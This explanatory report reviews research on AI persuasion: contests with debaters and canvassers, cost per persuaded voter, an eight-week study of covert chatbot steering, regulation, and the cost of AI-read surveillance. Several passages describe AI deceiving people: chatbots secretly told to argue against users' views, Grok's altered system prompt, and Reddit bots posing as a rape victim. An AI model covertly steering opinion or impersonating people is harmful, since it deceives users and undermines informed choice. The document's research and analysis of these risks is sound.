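The chat software also made the humans slower than they might be in practice. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and the human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. A real campaign could give its volunteers prepared paragraphs, with evidence, to paste in. Since speed seems to account for most of the AI's lead, pasting might close much of the gap. Volunteers would still have to find the right paragraph, and they could hold only a few conversations at once.

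### Raising money for Save the Children

People can change their answer on a 100-point opinion scale without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment asked them for money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising company, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AppcoUK's canvassers had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves, an approach that had worked well in their earlier research on political action.

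In the results published in June 2026, the canvassers raised donations by 6.4 percentage points of the bonus (about 6 pence per person) compared with the control group, and Claude raised them by 17.2 points (about 17 pence). Claude increased both the share of people who gave anything and the average gift among those who gave.

The participants also rated Claude higher on all seven techniques the researchers asked about, such as stirring emotions or helping people plan how to give. Claude's instructions covered only one of these, so it may have used several others spontaneously. But people who enjoy a conversation may rate everything about it highly, which makes these ratings weak evidence of why they donated.

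In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch, a writer at the research organization Forethought, objects that donations of a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about real ones. AppcoUK's donors had given an average of about £36.50 each from their own money, while the participants were giving away pence they had received for taking part. The experiment is good evidence that Claude could get people to act, not just agree, when the cost was trivial. It doesn't show whether Claude would still beat the canvassers at getting someone to set up a monthly payment.

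### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the participants back. The political conversations had typically taken place ten months earlier in the first two experiments and five months earlier in the third. The AI's effect on opinion had shrunk to 1.9 points, about 15% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also gave people from the donation experiment another £1, typically four and a half months after the conversation. Those who had talked to Claude no longer donated detectably more than the control group.

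These results do not mean that AI persuasion lasts longer than human persuasion, because if the debaters' 8.3-point effect had faded at the same rate, only about 1.2 points would have remained, which is easy to miss. The researchers also planned the follow-up only after the main experiments and did not preregister its analysis. Still, it covers a much longer period than most studies of AI persuasion. The large British study of 2025 found that chatbots kept more than a third of their effect after a month, and the conspiracy experiments found almost no fading after two months. Changes in views on ordinary policies may fade faster because people keep hearing arguments about those policies elsewhere.

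A persuader with one chance to talk to voters would therefore do best shortly before they vote. One who can talk to the same people every month might renew or even increase the effect, but the experiments did not test repeated conversations on the same issue.

### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Most campaigns spend more on advertisements than on conversations, so advertisements are often the more realistic alternative to chatbots. Zhongren Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasiveness between a chatbot using Claude 3.5 and a campaign advertisement. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with seven newer models and 19,145 participants.

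In the first experiment, in August 2025, some Americans watched a 30-to-60-second video advertisement arguing that illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. Others discussed the question with one of four chatbots. The advertisement raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, while all four chatbots raised it by more, with an average increase of 20.3 points.

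The same experiment was supposed to include an advertisement against raising the minimum wage, but a technical fault left viewers with a blank page. The researchers instead used a result from their earlier study, in which a similar advertisement had moved opinion by 9.7 points. After giving more weight to earlier participants who resembled the new ones, they estimated the advertisement's effect at 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. Without this weighting, the chatbots' lead would be 3.9 points instead of 7.7.

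A second experiment, in November 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 and retested Grok 4, but it included no advertisement, so the direct comparison covers only four models, one advertisement and one issue. That advertisement also had a far larger effect than the average presidential advertisement in 2016, whose effect was a fraction of a point. This is probably because few viewers had firm opinions about college fees for immigrants.

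The conversations also took more time than the advertisement. In the first experiment a typical chatbot wrote 614 words, which take about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, and participants also wrote their own messages. The advertisement may therefore have been more persuasive per minute of attention, which matters to a campaign that can hold people's attention for only a minute. But showing the same advertisement three times would probably not triple its effect, whereas a chatbot can make new points.

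### When information backfires

Chen and colleagues also tested the prompt that had worked best in the 2025 British study, which told the model to rely on facts and evidence. Averaged across the models, it was no better than simply asking the chatbot to persuade. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 points to 12.7 and GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 17.4 to 20.3 and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7. The drops for the GPT models are more convincing than the gains for Claude and Grok, because the corresponding gains in the first experiment were less than a point, well within the range of chance.

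To find out why, the researchers had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten strategies. Participants were persuaded most when the chatbot suggested an action, such as signing a petition or phoning a representative, and GPT-5 did this unusually often when it was not instructed to focus on information. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Shifts tended to be smaller when the chatbot openly rebutted the participant's view.

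These are correlations, and the cause may run the other way. A chatbot is more likely to suggest signing a petition once someone seems convinced, and more likely to keep rebutting someone who keeps objecting. The finding about sources also conflicts less with the claim-density research than it seems to. A chatbot that writes 600 words about the minimum wage makes plenty of claims whether or not it cites statistics, so the information prompt may have changed the style of the evidence more than the amount. The prompt's mixed results still matter for the comparison with debaters, because the researchers gave every AI system in that study an information-based strategy, and some might have done better with different instructions.

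### Typing to strangers for pay

All the contests with expert humans took place in writing, which suits AI. A person who types 34 words a minute can speak about 150, and an AI system talking at that pace would need about two minutes to deliver 294 words, so a spoken conversation would remove much of AI's speed advantage. It would also let human persuaders use their voice, appearance and standing, although there is limited evidence that these help much. According to research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, political messages are only slightly more persuasive on video than in writing, and attentive listening does not make video calls more persuasive.

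The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. This is realistic for a doorstep fundraiser, but not for a union representative, a priest or a sister. The Four Minute Men programme of the First World War relied on local speakers whom the audience knew. No experiment has tested an AI system against someone the listener already trusts.

The participants were also paid for their attention. Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion" in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), because a real canvasser has to stop people from shutting the door. Felix Simon accepts the experimental results in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), but argues that winning attention is harder than using it. This objection applies more to the size of the effects than to the ranking, since the debaters and canvassers had the same captive audience as the AI and were still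 less persuasive. But a good canvasser may owe much of her success to getting people to stop and talk, a skill the experiments did not measure.

Linch describes an experiment with an unpaid audience, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts apparently changed more minds than about 98% of the forum's users. Some of them posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, so the result may partly reflect lies that most human users would not tell. The forum's users had also asked for counterarguments, which makes them much easier to persuade than the average voter. Even with this example, Linch's best guess is that AI is between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broadest sense, which includes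 building relationships and shaping what large groups of people pay attention to.

### Who gains from a cheap expert

Suppose a developer wants to build on a playing field and a residents' association opposes the plan. The developer can already hire professional canvassers, while the residents have only a few volunteers. If both sides use the same chatbot, their arguments become more equal in quality, and the residents gain more because they started with less. Hackenburg and colleagues expect small charities, grassroots activists and people who represent themselves in court to benefit in the same way.

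The developer would still have more money to spend on reaching people with the chatbot. A large company, party or state could also pay to test different prompts and models, and the differences are large enough to make testing worthwhile. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 points and Grok 4 by 11.8, a gap about as large as the one between chatbots and the immigration advertisement. Anyone can use the better model once such results are public, but a campaign that runs its own tests can keep the findings private. How much advantage money buys therefore depends partly on whether the best models and the research on them stay open to everyone.

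If both sides have equally good chatbots, power may shift to the companies that supply them. A supplier could let its model argue for the playing field but not for the development, or make it better at arguing one case than the other. So far, the companies' models have rarely refused political work. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, every chatbot argued its assigned side, and in the second, only one conversation with Claude ended in a refusal. But GPT-5.2's resistance to promoting conspiracy theories shows that a model can decline to argue for particular views. Models that anyone can download limit the suppliers' power, provided they are nearly as persuasive as the companies' own.

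A supplier might also favour one side unintentionally. On both issues, the chatbots in the second experiment were better at moving people towards the Democratic position than towards the Republican one. The difference may be due to the models, the two issues or the participants. Each chatbot argued against its participant's existing view, so the two directions were tested on different people.

Listeners could gain as well, if a chatbot gives them more true and relevant information than they would have heard otherwise. In the contests with debaters and canvassers, some models were more accurate on average than the humans and others far less so. The benefit also depends on what the chatbot replaces, since one that gets one claim in ten wrong would improve on a misleading leaflet but not on a careful newspaper article.

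## Cost, exposure and the dispute over the effect on whole populations

When AI systems were more persuasive than human debaters and canvassers, both were talking to people who had already agreed to a conversation. A campaign first has to find people and get them to talk, which costs money whether a person or a program makes the argument.

### The price of a persuaded voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of changing one person's view with a chatbot and with an advertisement. It starts from two survey experiments on 10,417 people. In the first, some participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why illegal immigrants should pay the lower local college fees, while others discussed the question with a chatbot running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Either way, support rose by about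 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. It made no difference whether the chatbot admitted to being an AI or claimed to be human. The second experiment covered three issues and used ordinary campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. These were about as persuasive as the chatbot on one measure and slightly more persuasive on another.

Since the two tools persuaded about equally well, any large difference in cost had to come from exposure. The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by the share of people reached who change their view. For advertisements, Chen and colleagues assumed a price of $50 per thousand showings on YouTube, which campaign professionals had reported from the 2024 election. Google's figures were $2.70 to $8.10.

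People watching at home pay less attention than survey participants, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the survey effect would survive in real life. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues chose 1%, which reduces the lasting effect of 5 points to 0.05 points, or one viewer in 2,000. The sum is then

50/1000/0.0005 = $100

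In other words, the campaign pays $50 for a thousand showings and persuades half a person.

The researchers advertised the chatbot on Meta's platforms, first without offering payment and then with an offer of $1. They also estimated the cost of hiring participants through Prolific, a website for paid surveys. The costs per conversation include about 5 cents for running the model.

| Recruitment | Spending | Conversations | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
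|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, unpaid | $199.74 | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement, $1 offered | $264.35 | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | – | – | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column assumes that each conversation has the same lasting effect as in the survey, 5 points, so it takes 20 conversations to persuade one person. The published version of the article puts the range at $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

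Almost all of this money goes on getting people to start a conversation with the chatbot. If the model were free, a persuaded voter would cost only $1 less. Musser calculated that AI can cut the cost of writing propaganda by two-thirds or more, but that hardly helps a campaign that spends most of its money finding people to talk to. A chatbot conversation is still cheaper than one on a doorstep, which costs about $6.70 in wages at the rates assumed earlier for deep canvassing.

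### Why advertisements may be cheaper

The ranking depends on Chen and colleagues' assumption that advertisements achieve 1% of their survey effect and chatbots achieve 100%. They had reason to discount advertisements, since field experiments often find almost no effect and experts tend to be overconfident about what persuades people. People who reply to a chatbot are also paying attention, while people may leave an advertisement running without watching it. But the researchers acknowledge that survey participants may be easier to persuade than other people, and chat transcripts suggested that the people they recruited through Meta were less persuadable or less engaged.

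They also counted anyone who typed at least one statement as having had a conversation, although the typical survey participant wrote four messages. Only 73 of the 102 people who responded to the offer of $1 made at least two statements. Counting only those people raises the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to $73.

Chen and colleagues did not publish costs for the experts' other estimates, but those costs can be calculated from their formula. The table keeps the survey effect at 5 points and changes only the share of that effect that survives and the price of a showing.

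| Share of survey effect that survives | Cost at $50 per thousand showings | Cost at $8.10 per thousand showings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (lowest estimate) | $100 | $16.20 |
| 2% | $50 | $8.10 |
| 14% (median estimate) | $7.14 | $1.16 |
| 60% (highest estimate) | $1.67 | $0.27 |

If advertisements keep 14% of their survey effect, as the median expert estimates, they persuade a voter for about $7, roughly a seventh of the cost of the cheapest chatbot method. Even at the higher price, advertisements cost less per persuaded voter than every chatbot method once they keep slightly more than 2% of their survey effect. If chatbots also kept only 14%, they would cost between $341 and $526 per persuaded voter.

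Newer models narrow this gap but do not close it. In the experiment Chen and colleagues ran in August 2025, chatbots were about 1.5 times as persuasive as an advertisement on immigration and 2.3 times as persuasive on the minimum wage. If that advantage lasted as long as the original effect, and recruitment cost the same, the cheapest method would cost $21 to $32 per persuaded voter. That is far below $100 but still about three to four and a half times the $7 for advertisements.

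A "persuaded voter" in these figures is someone who still supports lower college fees for immigrants five weeks later, an issue on which few people have firm opinions. The figures therefore do not show the price of a vote in a presidential election. The average presidential advertisement in 2016 moved voting intentions by only 0.7 points in surveys. If 14% of that effect survived, a vote would cost about $51 at $50 per thousand showings, and more if the effect then faded before polling day.

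The number of votes a campaign can win at these prices also depends on how many people it can reach. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so hiring all of them would yield about 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, 73 (0.9%) had a conversation with at least two statements. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Chen and colleagues estimate that a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes. This is lower than the Meta figure only because of the 1% assumption, and at 14% the same month of advertising would win 294,000 votes.

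### Eight weeks of covert argument

A company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't need to recruit users. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how far such a company could change its users' opinions without telling them. The researchers built a chatbot service with web search and voice, running on the models DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. They paid participants, but only 4,423 people enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand of those invited.

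Participants first used the service for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks from 5 August 2026, 1,422 people used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone without conditions. The other 1,738 used the ordinary version. At the end, 632 of the people who had used the ordinary version had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

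The chatbot's hidden instruction was to wait for an opening, such as a question about jobs, taxes or automation, and then add one or two sentences for or against a basic income, at most once per conversation. Velez and colleagues chose the subject because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits naturally into talk about work and money. But openings were rare, and after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the argument. The researchers therefore added suggested questions about money and an economic news story to everyone's version of the service. By the end, 60% of the group had encountered the argument at least once. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of their conversations.

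The covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated one question, about paying every adult $1,500 a month, as a referendum. The covert argument would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point (margin of error −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation by 21 points.

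### Low exposure is only part of the explanation

Two in five members of the covert group never encountered the argument, but that does not fully explain the small effect. Dividing the effect by the share of people exposed (0.034/0.60) raises it only to about 0.06. Velez and colleagues did a similar calculation, counting only people with whom the chatbot had argued its assigned side, and got 0.068. Both figures are less than a fifth of the 0.36 for the open conversation.

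The third of participants predicted to give the chatbot the most openings for persuasion had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third predicted to give the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The researchers based these predictions on each person's chats from the first four weeks. Even the top third averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations in eight weeks, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of heavy repetition.

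The covert argument was also much shorter. The sentences about basic income came to 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in the open one. If persuasion rose in proportion to the number of words, 54 words would have an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, well within the margin of error of the researchers' estimate of 0.068. This fits earlier evidence that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information.

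Timing probably also widened the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, but some people had last encountered the covert argument weeks earlier. In the large British study of 2025, 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. At that rate, the open conversation's effect would shrink from 0.36 to 0.13–0.15, about twice the covert effect on those who received it. Velez and colleagues had planned to measure how long both effects lasted but cancelled the second survey because the covert effect was so small.

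The models could shift opinion more than this. In a preliminary test, an open conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and by 0.82 with Claude. The researchers also tested a hidden instruction on a subject that participants had to discuss. During the first four weeks, they paid people to talk to the chatbot about social media, and secretly told it to present social media either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant therefore works better when the chatbot is answering a question about the subject than when it has to work the subject into a conversation about something else.

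Users noticed even the restrained version. On five-point scales, the covert group rated the chatbot 0.13 points more likely to be trying to persuade them than the control group did, and they were 0.14 points less inclined to keep using it. They sent about as many messages as other participants, but the researchers were paying them for at least ten conversations a week, and unpaid users might have left.

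The result is not an upper limit on covert persuasion, because a company could train its model to be more persuasive, argue at greater length or steer users on many subjects at once. But the company would then be easier to catch, and it would probably achieve less on subjects where people already had firm opinions.

### The sceptics' case

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* that fears about AI's effect on public opinion are likely to prove exaggerated. They expect that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting changes in opinion will remain difficult to produce on a large scale. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, also thinks AI is unlikely to affect election results significantly in the near future, but he worries about a slow loss of trust in institutions.

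More broadly, sceptics argue that people pay little attention to politics. Messages vary far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so a better persuader achieves little without a larger audience. Sceptics also argue that opinions drift back after a message has changed them, and that opponents can use the same tools to cancel out much of each other's gains. The small role of AI in the 2024 elections is consistent with these arguments.

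### Scarce attention

There is good evidence for the first premise. Fewer than one in a hundred people responded to the Meta advertisement, and people rarely bring up politics with a chatbot. According to Anthropic data that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections, concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom to vote for. Politics, public policy and social issues more broadly came up in 5.75%. The people who ask about politics are also likely to be the most engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change.

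Even if only a small share of chatbot conversations concern elections, they can reach many people. Six of the main chatbots together already had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025. Suppose 10 million Americans each have ten conversations a week with the same chatbot. If 0.51% of those conversations concern elections, that comes to 510,000 a week. At the prices Chen and colleagues paid, recruiting that many people would cost a campaign between $1.2 million and $1.9 million a week, whereas the chatbot's owner pays nothing to recruit them. These users have also chosen the subject themselves, as in the social media test, so a slanted answer can be as long as an honest one.

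A campaign, or a foreign propagandist with a thousand fake accounts, therefore has much more trouble getting people's attention than a company whose product they already consult. It is uncertain what such a company could achieve in those half a million conversations, because nearly all the users want facts, not advice, and a false claim about an election is easy to expose.

### Control of exposure

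*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* supports the second premise by noting that high-exposure content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. The chatbot experiments fit this pattern. In late 2025, the most persuasive of four leading models was only 1.6 times as persuasive as the least persuasive. Exposure varies far more, from the 172 X followers of one covert operation's news brand to the millions of people a national broadcaster reaches.

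The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* suggests that the main risk may come more from the scale, speed and coordination of AI content than from how persuasive any single message is. This is plausible only if scale means the number of people reached.

But if exposure matters most, so does control over the few services that reach large audiences. Velez and colleagues cite Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which in May 2025 started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation. The Nazis began using German radio to reach its existing audience two days after Hitler's appointment. Anyone who can edit a popular chatbot's system prompt could do much the same in minutes, without hiring announcers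 or writing scripts.

The episode also showed how clumsy steering fails. People who had asked about baseball could easily notice an answer about South Africa, and newspapers were soon making fun of it. No one knows whether any users came to believe the claims. The covert experiment was in effect a more careful version of the same thing. The researchers who ran it conclude that a company faces a trade-off, since a chatbot that argues more often or more forcefully persuades more people but is easier to detect.

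Fear of losing customers restrains companies more than it restrains governments. Nyhan and colleagues, though generally sceptical, expect some of the greatest political effects where states control AI development and can build their preferred account of events into the models. Users in such a country may have no independent chatbot to switch to, and the authorities can punish newspapers that report the bias. The sceptics' second premise is sound, but it concerns who is likely to have influence and does not show that nobody will.

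### Fading and repetition

The effect of a single conversation wears off. Five to ten months after people talked to the AI systems that beat champion debaters, about 85% of the effect had gone. But voters hear repeatedly from parties, newspapers and friends, and they could hear from a chatbot every day.

*The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) makes the point about media in general. One campaign advertisement is such a small part of a person's lifetime exposure to political communication that it may have almost no measurable effect, even if that exposure as a whole largely determines what the person believes. Experiments that add one more advertisement therefore cannot show whether media have hardly any effect or a very large one that builds slowly.

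Simple arithmetic shows how repetition could offset fading. Suppose a conversation moves someone 10 points and 40% of the shift is left a month later. After a second conversation the total is 10 + 4, or 14 points, and after a third it is 15.6. If the conversations continue every month, the shift right after each one approaches

10/(1 − 0.4) = 16.7 points

and falls back to about 6.7 points before the next. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is unlikely, because a persuader runs out of new arguments and the listener may run out of patience.

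The best evidence for lasting effects comes from Fox News, which moved viewers to the right over two decades with no sign that they were getting used to it. There is little evidence about AI. Velez and colleagues surveyed participants every week during the eight weeks of covert argument and found no growing effect, but participants received only two or three brief mentions on average. Baum and colleagues consider the kind of test needed to detect effects that build up over time too large for researchers. A company with a hundred million users could easily run one, though it would be hard to justify.

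Fading therefore limits a service people use every day less than a campaign that gets one chance to talk to a voter. The possibility that small effects accumulate is a good reason not to treat one-off experiments as conclusive, but it is not evidence that the effects do accumulate.

### Competition and close elections

Opposing persuaders can cancel each other out by making the opposite case, as when both parties advertise in the same town, or by attacking the source. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warning participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28%, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. Among participants who saw no warning, 34% gave up the economic misconception they had started with, compared with 22% of those who saw one. Warned participants still engaged with the chatbot, writing more and arguing back more than the others.

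Nearly three-quarters of the effect survived, so this defence is only partial. It also works against accurate chatbots, since ChatGPT in this experiment was arguing for the consensus view among economists. A party that teaches its supporters to distrust AI therefore makes them harder to correct as well as to manipulate.

For competing messages to cancel out, each side also needs comparable tools and must know what the other is telling people. A campaign can watch its opponent's television advertisements and answer them the next day, but it cannot see a million private chatbot conversations. A rival may also be unable to buy the same service if the supplier refuses to work for one side or a government controls who may operate a chatbot. German voters in 1933 had no opposition radio station to tune in to, so competing broadcasts could not cancel each other out.

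Even small effects that remain despite competition could matter in a close election. Suppose half of the voters in a state use one chatbot, and its owner covertly moves 1% of them from one candidate to the other. One candidate gains half a point and the other loses half a point, so the margin shifts by a full point, which is more than the 0.77 points by which Trump won Wisconsin in 2016.

But this 1% comes from the experiment on basic income, where the margin of error included no effect and few people had firm opinions. Campaign contact shortly before a general election changes the vote of only about one voter in 800. If the chatbot did no better, the gap would change by about an eighth of a point, which would decide only an exceptionally close race. Rain, a long queue or a badly designed ballot paper could also decide such a race. The risk to close elections is a good reason to prevent covert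 steering, but it isn't evidence that AI can control what a population thinks.

Together, the sceptics' premises make a strong case that AI has not given ordinary campaigns and propagandists much more power over mass opinion. The case is weaker for the owners of widely used chatbots, who can reach the same people repeatedly without paying for exposure. The covert experiment suggests that they, too, would find it hard to change opinions without attracting attention, at least by adding a sentence or two to conversations about something else.

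### How the public reacts to AI campaigners

A campaign that uses AI openly may lose goodwill. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to name a political or social issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign that opposed their view on that issue and wanted to contact them. The description, which was varied at random, said that they would talk to either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and that the aim was either to inform or to persuade them.

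People rated contact with a chatbot as less acceptable than contact with a human, by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.55 in Britain. They also thought worse of the organization behind it, by 0.55 and 0.48 points, and were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. People reacted similarly to open attempts to persuade them, which had a stronger effect than the use of AI on how much they felt their freedom was under threat. The two effects did not reinforce each other. In Britain, using AI damaged the organization's reputation less when people already knew that the organization wanted to persuade them.

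Yet people were just as willing to talk to the chatbot as to the human. The estimated difference was 0.02 points in the United States and 0.03 in Britain, and either could easily be due to chance. Britons who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot, perhaps because they had less to fear from disagreeing with a machine. The encounter was hypothetical, so people might respond differently to a real message.

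Voters may think less of a campaign for using a chatbot and still be persuaded by its messages. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy and told only some of them that AI had written it. The label did not make the message less persuasive.

Public disapproval therefore harms a party or charity that depends on its reputation and has to disclose its use of AI, but an operator who hides behind invented names has no reputation to lose. Rules that require labels help people know whom they are dealing with and make campaigns answerable for what their chatbots say, but the labels are unlikely to stop persuasion.

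### How developers and regulators classify the risk

AI companies have disagreed about whether persuasion is one of AI's most serious dangers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which abilities the company tests before release and what safeguards they require. Its first version, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four main risk categories, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. In 2024 OpenAI rated its model o1 a "medium" risk for persuasion. Chen and colleagues criticized this rating because it relied mainly on people's judgements of how persuasive a message seemed, which are a poor guide to whether the message changes anyone's mind.

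OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework's tracked categories in April 2025. The revised framework concentrates on severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through measures such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning and looking for influence operations among its customers. These measures apply to customers and offer no protection against a developer that steers its own model.

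Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which defines levels of ability at which a model needs extra protection. A model reaches the new level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. Both companies reserve their frameworks for extreme harm, but they disagree about whether persuasion could plausibly cause it.

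Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

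These conditions exclude most political persuasion. A chatbot that openly argues for a tax cut with accurate facts is clearly legal. One that secretly argues against its users' views on basic income uses a deceptive technique, but a prosecutor would have to show that the technique appreciably impaired their ability to decide for themselves and that a changed opinion amounted to significant harm. The ban applies much more clearly to a chatbot that tricks a lonely pensioner out of her savings than to one that slightly changes the opinions of a million voters.

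The Act deals with elections mainly through a separate category, high-risk systems, which includes AI systems intended to influence votes. Their providers must manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. The Act exempts systems that only help a campaign organize itself and whose output voters do not see. Under an amendment in July 2026, the duties on providers will not apply until December 2027.

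In July 2025 the EU also published a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose models. It lists harmful manipulation, including attempts to distort the beliefs of whole populations, as one of four large-scale risks that signatories must assess. OpenAI signed the code, and so committed to assessing a risk it had removed from its own framework three months earlier.

Persuasion tests that measure only how far paid participants change their minds would miss much of what determines that danger. Velez and colleagues recommend also measuring how often people encounter persuasive content in ordinary use. They also suggest independent audits, in which outsiders repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and look for sudden changes in its answers. Covert persuasion is difficult to hide from such an audit because the chatbot has to put its argument into words to influence anyone.

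## Automated surveillance, extortion and enforcement

Police can monitor people without getting their attention, whereas a persuasion campaign fails if people scroll past its advertisement or close the chat. A person who never reads a government message still leaves records by carrying a phone, buying train tickets and writing to friends. Coercers need people's attention only for the threat, which people have good reason to listen to.

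A coercer has other limits. Earlier secret police needed enormous staffs, and those staffs could stop obeying.

### From a phone call to a punishment

To punish someone for a remark on the telephone, a government has to collect the call, turn it into searchable text, find the remark among millions of others, judge what it means and act on it. Computers took over much of the collecting and searching long before language models existed. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) describes the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system whose first phase was complete by 2005. It linked population databases to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and ticket offices. If a blacklisted petitioner, someone known for taking complaints to higher authorities, booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. Other software searched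 websites for keywords and helped the police trace the people who had posted them.

Keyword searches are cheap to run but easy to evade. Chinese internet users wrote "river crab", which sounds like the word for "harmony", when they meant censorship, and "May 35th" for 4 June, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. Officials could add each phrase to the list, but the software would also flag harmless text, such as seafood recipes. A language model can usually distinguish the two from context. It can also identify a suspicious conversation that contains no suspicious words, such as a plan to meet at "the same place as last time".

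Speech used to be even harder to monitor, because a recorded call was of little use until someone who knew the language had listened to it. Since 2022 anyone has been able to download software that transcribes dozens of languages on an ordinary computer. Image models can describe a photograph or read a banner in a video.

Acting is the step that machines have changed least, except where the punishment is itself digital. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of 1,317 bank customers red. Many had planned to protest because they could not withdraw their savings. A red code barred its holder from trains and public buildings, so a few officials at computers did work that would otherwise have taken hundreds of police officers. But the officials still had to choose to do it, and the city punished five of them after a public outcry.

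### Reading a million people's messages

Suppose a government has obtained the messages of a million people who each write 600 words a day. At 240 words a minute, reading each day's 600 million words would take about 41,700 hours, the work of about 5,200 people on eight-hour shifts, seven days a week. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that even fast readers manage fewer than ten words a second. At ten words a second, the job would still take about 2,100 people.

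Companies charge for language models by the token, a word or part of a word. In English, 600 million words come to about 800 million tokens. If the model also gets 200 tokens of instructions for each person and returns a verdict of 20 tokens, it reads a billion tokens and writes 20 million. In 2025 Google's small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cost $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written, so the daily bill would be

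1,000 × $0.10 + 20 × $0.40 = $108

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model, cost $3 and $15.

| Reader | Cost per day | Cost per person watched, per year |
|---|---|---|
| People paid $10 an hour | $417,000 | $152 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $3,300 | $1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $108 | $0.04 |

These are list prices from 2025, so they probably overstate the current cost of reading messages to the same standard. A supplier might forbid this use, but a government could run a downloaded model on its own computers. The figures leave out the cost of getting the messages, which can be the hard part. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, so the police have to get into one of those devices.

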